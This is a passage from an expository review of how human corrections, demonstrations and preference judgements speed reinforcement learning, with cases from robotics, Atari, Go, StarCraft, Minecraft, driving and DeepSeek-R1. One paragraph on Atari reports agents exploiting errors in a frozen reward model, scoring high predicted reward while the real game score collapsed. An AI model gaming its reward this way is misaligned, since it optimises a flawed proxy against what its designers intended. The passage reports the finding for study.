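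*ReF-HIL* uses people's successes to correct value estimates that are too low. Early in practice, a learner has few successes to learn from and tends to underestimate actions whose rewards come much later. ReF-HIL therefore trains a separate set of estimates using successful human experience. It penalises the learner's estimate for a human-like action only when that estimate is below the separate one. If the separate estimate is 0.6, a learner's estimate of 0.2 is penalised but 0.8 is not, so the learner can still discover that the action is better than the human data suggest. ReF-HIL also lowers the estimates for up to ten robot actions before each takeover, which counters the problem of jams that look promising.

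A second component, the "fence", limits how far the policy can depart from human-like actions. Within this limit, the policy is optimised only for higher value, with no penalty for differing from the person.

ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of trials on its five tasks and first reached 90 per cent after 18 to 63 minutes of practice. The value anchor accounts for much of this. On the hardest task, threading two cable branches into slots, success fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent without it. Removing the fence lowered success on the same task by 18 percentage points. On fitting a gear, however, removing the fence raised success from 95 to 100 per cent and roughly halved the time taken, so even a loose constraint based on human actions can reduce performance. A stricter constraint did more harm. When the researchers added a penalty for differing from the human-like action inside the fence,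 success at cable routing after 70 minutes was 45 per cent instead of 90, though this compares only one training run of each kind.

*ROVE* accounts for the humanoid operators' hesitation by marking the moment when they begin to make steady progress. It places a penalty there as large as the one for failing the task, which gives low values to the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling beforehand but not to the recovery afterwards. The value estimates also lean towards the better outcomes seen from each state, because an average would include many clumsy attempts. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 57 to 87 per cent on the toaster task.

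### Automating the takeover

If people take over mainly when progress stalls, a program might detect the stall and step in for them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built such a program on top of HIL-SERL. It estimates the value $V_t$ of the robot's situation on a scale where 1 means success, and computes a risk score

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big],$$

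where $\Delta V$ is the change in value at each of the last $K$ steps, $\epsilon$ is here the progress expected per step, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. A single bad step adds little. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the value stays flat for ten steps, the score is about 0.14 at $V_t = 0.3$ and 0.02 at $V_t = 0.9$, ignoring the weights, so the program is less likely to interrupt a robot that has nearly finished.

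When the score is high enough, the program searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation. It sets a better state from later in that attempt as the goal, and a separate policy steers the robot towards it. Across five tasks, humans controlled 14.6 per cent of training steps, compared with 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL. Successes rose only from 81 to 88 in 100 trials. The program works less well on failures unlike any in its memory.

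UniIntervene learns its intervention rules before practice starts and then keeps them fixed, although a robot needs different help as it improves. *UniIntervene++* therefore learns when and how to intervene during practice. It repeatedly chooses between leaving the policy in control, steering the arm back towards a successful recorded path, and running a task-specific program that combines ready-made movements such as reaching and gripping. Each kind of help carries a small penalty. The system also periodically makes the policy work unaided, because success with constant help would not show whether the policy had improved. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, while its unaided success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

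Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54.03 per cent for HIL-SERL and 18.84 per cent for UniIntervene. Average success was 89.7 per cent, against 83.7 per cent for each of the other two methods, a difference of 18 successes in 300 trials. People stepped in mainly early in training, when the policy was still likely to act unsafely.

Automated assistance still controlled about 55 per cent of the steps. The task-specific program mattered most, as success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed it. The program has to suit the task and needs reliable estimates of where the objects are. The figure of 0.77 per cent includes time at the controls but not the work of preparing the program.

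## Judgements of the learner's attempts

Unlike a correction, a judgement does not require the person to know what the robot should have done, so it suits tasks that people cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

A judge can rate a single attempt, pick the better of two, or signal that an unfinished attempt is making progress. *OHP-RL* also treats an operator's takeover as a judgement, since it suggests that they preferred their own action to the robot's. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that yes-or-no ratings take little effort, but that training needs more of them because each contains less information.

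### Turning comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning can require millions of scored steps, far more than anyone could judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a reward model, a network that learns from a person's judgements and then scores the learner's behaviour in that person's place. Three processes run at the same time:

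1. The policy practises and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The computer shows a person pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the sums of these rewards over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

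$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}.$$

The predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is the logistic function of that clip's summed reward minus the second's. If the sums are 2 and 1, the prediction is 73 per cent. Training minimises the logarithmic loss, as in behavioural cloning, so this pair contributes 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Because people sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, so no prediction can exceed 95 per cent.

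With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, so all 700 took less than an hour. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, though nobody had written a reward function for a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to fine-tune language models, and researchers disagree about how this affected the pace of capability growth.

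The person has to keep judging as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one *Pong* policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on endlessly.

### A judge at the lock

Judgements help with specification more than with exploration, because a judge can rank only what the learner has tried. Suppose a person compares failed attempts at the forty-choice lock and can see only that it stayed shut. Every comparison is then a tie, so the reward model learns to score all failures equally. The judge adds nothing, because the lock already shows whether an attempt succeeded.

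Now suppose that the judge can see inside the lock and tell which attempt got further before its first wrong choice. The learner makes one attempt, repeats it with the first choice changed, and asks which was better. It keeps the better attempt, changes the second choice and asks again, and so on for each later choice. The lock opens after at most 40 comparisons and 41 attempts. This is about the fewest comparisons possible, since each provides at most one bit of information and the combination contains 40 bits.

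How much a judge helps exploration therefore depends on how well they can recognise progress before the first success. This is easy when a robot is carrying a plug towards a socket, but much harder with a half-finished proof.

The same difference appears in theory. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. The number of attempts the learner needs grows roughly as $d^2$ if it receives a reward after each step, but exponentially with $d$ if it receives only the total at the end. Not every task has this gap, and they also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from final outcomes, or from comparisons between whole attempts, provided that the range of situations different policies can reach is not too large. But they show that a learner that fits a reward model separately and then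 uses it to explore can get stuck, never collecting the data that would correct the model.

### Judges and demonstrations in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues included the racing game *Enduro* among their Atari tests. A learner rarely passes another car by chance, so a simulated judge that considered only the score helped little. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, even if the learner did not pass it. The resulting policy outscored one trained with the same algorithm on the true game score.

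Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, identified two weaknesses of comparisons. If random exploration produces only a narrow range of behaviour, the judge has little to distinguish. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits per person-hour. At one comparison every three to five seconds, the maximum would be 720 to 1,200 bits an hour, but ties and predictable answers provide less than one bit each.

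They addressed both weaknesses by starting with demonstrations. The policy first learned from recorded play, using DQfD's pre-training, and then practised with a reward model that they trained on comparisons. They tested this on nine games:

- In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone led to no progress.
- In *Hero*, additional comparisons did not help unless the learner also had demonstrations.
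- In *Q\*bert*, demonstrations with 1,100 comparisons gave better results than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations.
- In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. They did harm in *Enduro*, where the demonstrator played poorly.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

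Most of these results come from a simulated judge that followed the game score. Real people's judgements worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. People preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, much as the *Enduro* judges had rewarded progress towards passing a car. Here, however, that preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour, as Murphy's ball-touching football agent did.

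Ibarz and colleagues also stopped updating reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new policies exploited errors in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. When judgements continued throughout training, people or the simulated judge could mark down such behaviour as it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation. A reward model that worked during training may therefore be unsafe to optimise once the judgements stop.

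### Getting more from each judgement

A comparison is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. If a new policy beats an old one 99 per cent of the time, asking which is better gives only 0.08 bits of information. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that always comparing new attempts with those of a fixed, weak policy can make exploration take exponentially long. It avoids this by comparing them with those of a policy that improves during training.

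The learner can also use uncertainty to decide what to try. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train several reward models and give the learner a bonus for behaviour that the models score differently. On simulated robot tasks, this reduced both the practice and the human feedback needed. *UBP2* (2026), which starts with no earlier data, also uses uncertainty to direct its exploration.

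Sometimes it is better to let the judge choose which attempts to compare. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a robot that is learning to walk and at first mostly falls over. If people make only the obvious comparison, that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. People also need to make less obvious comparisons, such as judging crawling forward to be better than lying still.

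Their interface displays all the recent behaviour as a map of similar clips, and the judge picks two groups to compare. Ten people with reinforcement-learning experience used the map and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each. The participants gave 87 per cent more preferences with the map, and their error rate was 10.8 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for ordinary pairs. The policies trained with the map earned 61 per cent more reward on average, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

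People can also give feedback continuously. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a person watches the agent and rates its performance from −1 to 1 by moving a mouse pointer. The computer shifts the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and adds them to the sparse reward from the environment. Fifty people without training in the task each gave ten minutes of feedback per agent. In two maze games, success rates were up to 30 per cent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agents needed half the training time to reach the same level. Agents guided by the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests explored the maze faster after two minutes of feedback. Ordinary agents eventually explored just as fast, so here the feedback mainly helped agents learn sooner what they would have learned anyway.

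After the ten minutes, a network that has learned to predict the person's ratings takes over. But people's standards change as the agent improves, so the same behaviour can get different ratings. They may reward wandering around at first and penalise it later. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing only ratings given within the same five seconds. The ten ratings in each window give 45 comparisons, and the method counts small differences as ties. With all 50 people's ratings, this did slightly worse than GUIDE in one of the maze games, because some people's ratings were poor. Combining the predictions of all 50 reward models solved that problem, and in both maze games the agents did better than with a dense reward designed by experts.

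### Judgements that only direct the search

Any policy that maximises a reward model also learns from the model's errors. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) point out that a reward has two separate functions, defining the learner's goal and guiding the search for a way to reach it. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses human judgements only to guide the search.

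The task is to reach a specified state, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. People see two states that the robot has already reached and pick the one closer to the goal. From these answers, a network learns to estimate the distance $d(s,g)$ from a state $s$ to the goal $g$, using the same logistic formula as a reward model. HuGE then picks a state to explore from, with probability proportional to

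$$e^{-\alpha\, d(s,g)},$$

where $\alpha$ determines how far to trust the estimates. With $\alpha = 1$, a state that seems two units closer is about seven times as likely to be picked. The policy returns to that state and takes random actions from there, as in Go-Explore.

The policy learns from the resulting attempts without using the judgements. An attempt that misses its goal is still a correct example of how to reach the state where the robot ended up. HuGE relabels the attempt with that state as its goal and trains the policy to repeat the actions when given that goal. This is called hindsight relabelling.

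Suppose the judges mistake a dead end in a maze for a place near the exit. A policy that maximised a reward model based on their answers might go to the dead end and stay there. HuGE would waste time exploring around the dead end, but its policy would only learn a correct route to that spot, and this would not count as a route to the exit. Every visited state also keeps some chance of being picked, so the search can eventually move on. Torne and colleagues conclude that wrong feedback slows learning without changing what the policy finally learns. But in a space as large as the lock's, the delay could be so long that the policy never learns the task in practice.

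In tests on six simulated tasks with simulated judges, HuGE did better than both exploration based on novelty and a reward model trained on the same kind of judgements. It still succeeded, though more slowly, when the researchers added a lot of noise to the judgements. It needed about half as many judgements as a method in which people directly choose the state to explore from, because the network applies earlier judgements to new states.

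For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries provided 2,678 comparisons. The researchers suggested that each person make 30, which took under two minutes on average. The robot learned faster from these comparisons than from the simulated judge, probably because people considered more than the simple distance measure the judge used. On a real robot, HuGE started from five demonstrations and needed about 130 comparisons over 20 hours to learn to pick up and place an object, and 150 over 6 hours to learn a drawing task.

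HuGE only works if someone can specify the goal as a state. It could not easily teach a backflip, which begins and ends in much the same position.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

Normally, a person can judge a learner's action only after the learner has taken it. For example, as Leike and Reddy (2019) explain in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a robot must drive into a ditch before anyone can mark the ditch as unsafe.

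ReQueST, the method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoids this by having people judge imagined behaviour. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded movements, then uses the model to generate four kinds of clip:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree, where an answer is most informative
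- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose loopholes
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged before.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Once they are satisfied with the reward model, the agent uses both models to plan its actions in the real environment. In a simple navigation task with a simulated judge, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75 per cent of the time, because they had found the goal quickly during training and never learned about the trap.

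The recordings in that test came from random movements, which could be dangerous. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, instead asked people to explore carefully. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena. One version had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring. Others spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve of how good each moment was.

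The agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. Contractors had most of the remaining falls themselves during the exploration stage. When the researchers removed every recording that included a fall and repeated the training, the agent was about as safe as before, so the environment model did not need examples of accidents. But judging took only 10 of the 170 hours, and people still had to do most of the exploring themselves.

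## Tasks learned both with and without human examples

The effect of human examples is easiest to judge where researchers have trained programs on the same task with and without them. Few of these comparisons isolate that effect, because the program trained without human examples is often newer and differs in other ways.

### Go

DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from 30 million positions in games played by human experts, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). One network learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself, while another learned to predict the winner. During a game, both networks guided a search through possible continuations. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

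Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which appeared in 2017, describe a training loop with four steps:

1. For each position, a single network gives a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction $v$ of who will win.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and produces better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
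3. The program plays both sides of a game using these better probabilities and records the result as $z = 1$ for a win or $-1$ for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p},$$

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.

The second part of this formula has the same form as the loss in behavioural cloning, except that the network copies its own search instead of a person. The search nearly always plays better than the network alone, which gives the network a better player to copy. At the end of training, the network's Elo rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75 per cent of games.

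AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

This result exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues compared the old and new designs on identical training data, two changes each added about 600 Elo points. After a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of the program that beat Lee, so the new design could account for most of the gap.

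AlphaGo Master is a closer match to AlphaGo Zero. It had the same network design and learning algorithm, but its training started from human games and it used hand-designed input features. Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, but lost to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11. The human games therefore gave Master no lasting advantage. They may have held it back slightly, but the hand-designed features could also explain the loss.

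The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It chose the human's move in 60.4 per cent of test positions, a record at the time. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and at first also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook it after about 20 hours and finished about 500 Elo points ahead.

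A network can predict professionals' moves better and still play worse, because a stronger move than the professional's counts as a wrong prediction. This comparison shows the limits of copying alone, but it provides little evidence about using human games as a starting point for further practice, as Master did.

In Go, learning from human games thus saved roughly a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders, a type of capture that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

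AlphaGo Zero still relied on some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that such a program is not a blank slate and can't handle variations of the game without more training. Later programs needed less of this knowledge. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and MuZero then learned without being given the rules.

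### Why playing against itself works

In self-play, a program plays against a current or earlier version of itself. This largely solves the exploration problem in Go. A random player would never beat a professional, but when two random players play each other, one of them wins, so the program has a win to learn from in its first game.

The opponent also improves along with the learner, so the two stay evenly matched and the learner's success rate stays near 50 per cent throughout training. In mathematics, Beliaev's method could achieve this only by continually adjusting the length of partial solutions.

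Self-play needs a game with a winner and a loser, so it can't directly help a robot insert a plug. Even in a game, if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program that only learns to beat its latest version may cycle through the three indefinitely without improving.

### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A player sees only part of the map and makes thousands of decisions in about ten minutes, choosing each time from around $10^{26}$ possible actions. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned the game with a great deal of human help. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes that help and tests its effect.

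AlphaStar first learned to copy human play from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players. At that stage it ranked above 84 per cent of human players. AlphaStar then trained for 44 days in a league, a growing collection of its current and past versions that played one another. Some versions, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the others, which helped prevent the circular learning that affects plain self-play. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of players in 2019.

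The league also controlled the difficulty of matches. Exploiters and struggling agents mostly played opponents at about their own level, because their chance of meeting a given opponent was proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of beating that opponent. Stronger agents instead played the opponents they found hardest to beat.

Vinyals and colleagues repeated the training in a simpler setting, with one map and one match-up, to measure how much the human games contributed. The ratings below are on a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0, the game's own "very easy" computer player scores 418, and its "elite" one scores 603.

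| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the copy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program was worse than the easiest built-in opponent. Practice that started from a program trained to copy human play added only 84 points to copying alone, and the penalty added another 380. So the human games helped most when they kept influencing the program during practice.

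Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of air units. A program that has learned to fight well on the ground will lose more games if it starts building aircraft, until it also learns to use them. Using them takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Small random changes are very unlikely to produce this sequence, and reinforcement learning discourages every step towards it. Human players have already worked out how to use aircraft, and the penalty stops the program from forgetting what it learned from them before that knowledge becomes useful.

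Human games made a very large difference over the test's $10^{10}$ steps of practice, even with a fast simulator, a clear winner and opponents at every level. The test doesn't rule out learning StarCraft from scratch with more practice.

### Minecraft

In Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. A common test is to obtain a diamond, which requires a long sequence of items, from wood to an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one.

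In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos show the screen but not which keys the players pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their actions, and trained a network to infer each action from the images before and after it. This network labelled the online videos, and a policy then learned to copy the labelled actions. Training the policy took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

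The researchers then applied reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They compared three starting points:

- From a random start, the policy earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. Cutting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacks half the time has a chance of $2^{-60}$, or about one in a billion billion.
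- From the general copy of human play, the policy learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the iron.
- From a copy with extra training on videos of the early game, it made iron pickaxes in over 80 per cent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 per cent.

The early-game videos were a subset of the same collection, so the third policy did better without any new human data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the improvement to crafting. People nearly always make simple tools in their first few minutes, so the policy trained to imitate early-game play made them often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The extra training had improved the policy's coverage, which adding more hours of recordings doesn't necessarily do.

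As with AlphaStar, a penalty for moving away from the policy trained to imitate humans was essential. Without it, progress stopped after 100,000 games, probably because the agent lost the ability to make tools while it was still learning to gather wood.

A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, a program that found diamonds without human examples. It learns a model of its environment, called a world model, and improves its policy by practising inside it. It needed nine days on a single graphics processor and 100 million steps in the game, about 1/140 of VPT's practice. All ten of its training runs found at least one diamond, while none of the three standard algorithms the researchers tested found any.

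DreamerV3's task, however, was easier than the one VPT failed to learn from a random start. VPT's policies used a mouse and keyboard as people do, and had to drag items around a menu to make a tool. DreamerV3 could make a tool with a single action, and its version of the game did not require it to hold down a key for long to break a block. These changes removed much of the search. In effect, people helped DreamerV3 by simplifying its actions instead of showing it what to do. It was still far less reliable than the VPT policy trained on human examples, finding diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of games by the end of training, even though its games could last 30 minutes instead of ten.

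Two of the same researchers later returned to human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practises in the real game. It trains a world model on the recordings, learns to copy the players' actions, and then applies reinforcement learning inside the world model. The aim was to test a method for training robots, since practising on a robot with a half-trained policy can be slow and dangerous.

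Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 60-minute games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a policy that started from Gemma 3, a large model pre-trained on images and text, and cloned the same recordings. Before reinforcement learning, VPT's best cloned policy rarely got past making sticks, although it had learned from about 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4. Practice therefore mattered even when it took place entirely inside a learned model. Dreamer 4 had one advantage over VPT, which was a fixed sequence of prompts that specified the next item to aim for.

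Most of the recordings did not need to include the players' actions. A world model trained with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours scored 85 per cent as high on one measure of image quality as one trained with actions for all of them, and just as high on another.

### Driving

The games used in these comparisons have a clear measure of success. In driving, much of what people want is hard to express as a reward, so human examples help specify the goal as well as guide exploration.

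Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared imitation, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two at Waymo, a company that develops driverless cars. They used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, which they cut into ten-second segments. The mixed method maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

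where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of human recordings and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward $R$ only penalised getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road.

In the most difficult segments, the mixed method had 38 per cent fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone and 40 per cent fewer than reinforcement learning alone. Imitation did well in ordinary traffic, where it had many examples, but much worse in rare and dangerous situations. When the researchers trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of segments, imitation's performance fell sharply, while the mixed method still worked well.

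Reinforcement learning alone produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration, which the reward did not penalise. A more detailed reward might have helped, but someone would have had to write down what good driving is. The human recordings supplied that information instead.

This is a fairer comparison than most, but even the version without imitation depended on people, because it practiced in scenes from the recordings. The other vehicles in those scenes repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car, so the simulation became less accurate the further the car strayed from what the human driver had done.

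### Language models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and described both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero began with reinforcement learning, while R1 first trained on a few thousand examples of long reasoning.

R1-Zero received a reward for correct answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems, and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. At each of 10,400 training steps, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor's.

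The model's answers became longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" often mark the points where the model reconsiders.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its reward depended on the answer and the format, so training did not discourage either problem. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered.

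R1 was designed to fix these problems. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) sets out its four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on the few thousand initial examples, which show reasoning in a conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, which the model from the second stage had written, and about 200,000 samples of other kinds.
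4. More reinforcement learning, partly with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, DeepSeek kept the initial set small so that it would not restrict the ways of reasoning the model could discover later. The book also describes R1 as the first fully open model to match or exceed OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, on major benchmarks, and says R1's recipe has since become the standard reference.

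R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without worked examples chosen to teach reasoning. R1's initial examples and later training stages mainly made its answers more readable and the model more broadly useful. Because R1 had both, it is hard to tell how much the initial examples contributed on their own.

R1-Zero started from a base model that had already learned from human text, so it did not learn strictly from scratch. Before any reinforcement learning, that model could read the questions, write mathematics and solve 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems. If every problem were equally hard for it, a group of 16 attempts at one problem would contain at least one success 93 per cent of the time.

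A model with random weights would have no such advantage. If an acceptable answer needed ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, random output would produce them about once in $10^{45}$ attempts. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even its first game had a winner, but a language model without pre-training would probably never earn its first reward.

### When learning from scratch is feasible

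To learn without human examples, a program needs fast practice and an accurate simulation. AlphaGo Zero could simulate Go perfectly from the rules, and played 4.9 million games in three days, about 19 per second. A robot that takes ten seconds to try inserting a plug would need a year and a half of continuous work to make as many attempts. World models reduce the amount of real practice needed, but they have to be trained on either the program's own experience, as in DreamerV3, or human recordings, as in Dreamer 4.

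Success also has to be easy to measure. Go has a winner and a mathematics problem has a correct answer, but good driving and readable reasoning have no equally simple test, so human examples or judgements have to supply part of the goal.

Finally, the difficulty has to suit the learner at every stage. In two-player games, self-play provides an opponent of suitable strength. Rewards for intermediate items partly met this need in Minecraft. For language models, problems can be chosen or generated at the right level, as in *Frontier Learning*.

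StarCraft had all of these, but the program trained without human games still failed, so they are not always enough. The learner must also be able to reach good strategies through small changes that each improve its results. Go seems to allow this, but a program learning to use aircraft in StarCraft gets worse before it gets better.

| Task | With human examples | Without them | Other differences |
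|---|---|---|---|
| Go: AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | Started from human games; rated 4,858 | 29 million games in 40 days; rated 5,185 | Master also had hand-designed features |
| Go: copying and self-play | Predicted 60.4% of human moves; ahead for about 20 hours | Predicted fewer human moves; about 500 points stronger in the end | The copy had no practice |
| StarCraft: AlphaStar | 971,000 games in the main run; rated 1,540 in the simpler test | Rated 149 in the simpler test | None intended; practice limited to $10^{10}$ steps |
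| Minecraft: VPT | 70,000 hours of video; diamonds in almost 20% of games | Almost no reward | None in the reinforcement-learning task |
| Minecraft: Dreamer 4 and DreamerV3 | 2,541 hours of play, no practice in the game; diamonds in 0.7% of games | 100 million steps; diamonds in 0.4% of games | DreamerV3 had simpler actions and shorter games; Dreamer 4 had prompts |
| Driving: Waymo | Over 100,000 miles plus a reward; 40% fewer failures in hard cases | More failures, swerving and abrupt acceleration | Both practised in recorded human scenes |
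| Reasoning: R1 and R1-Zero | A few thousand initial examples; matched or exceeded o1 on major benchmarks; more readable | 77.9% on AIME 2024; mixed languages | Both pre-trained on human text; R1 had extra training stages |

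## Whether human examples limit what a learner can reach

In Go, the program that started from human games ended up slightly weaker than the one that started from random play. Some researchers see this as part of a general pattern, in which human examples speed up learning at first and hold it back later. In its strictest form, their argument runs:

1. A program that copies people can do no better than the people it copies.
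2. Reinforcement learning that starts from such a copy searches only near it.
3. Human practice therefore limits how good the program can become.

### The case for a ceiling

David Silver, the architect of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a prominent case for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitating people produces broad competence, but argue that it can't produce a new theorem or technology, because these lie outside existing human data. They add that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong model.

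Copying also passes on mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine that a program trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these stages by testing their ideas against the world, which a program that only learns their conclusions cannot do.

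Human judgement imposes a separate limit. If experts score a plan before anyone tries it, the learner can't discover strategies whose merits the experts fail to see. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of rating the recipe.

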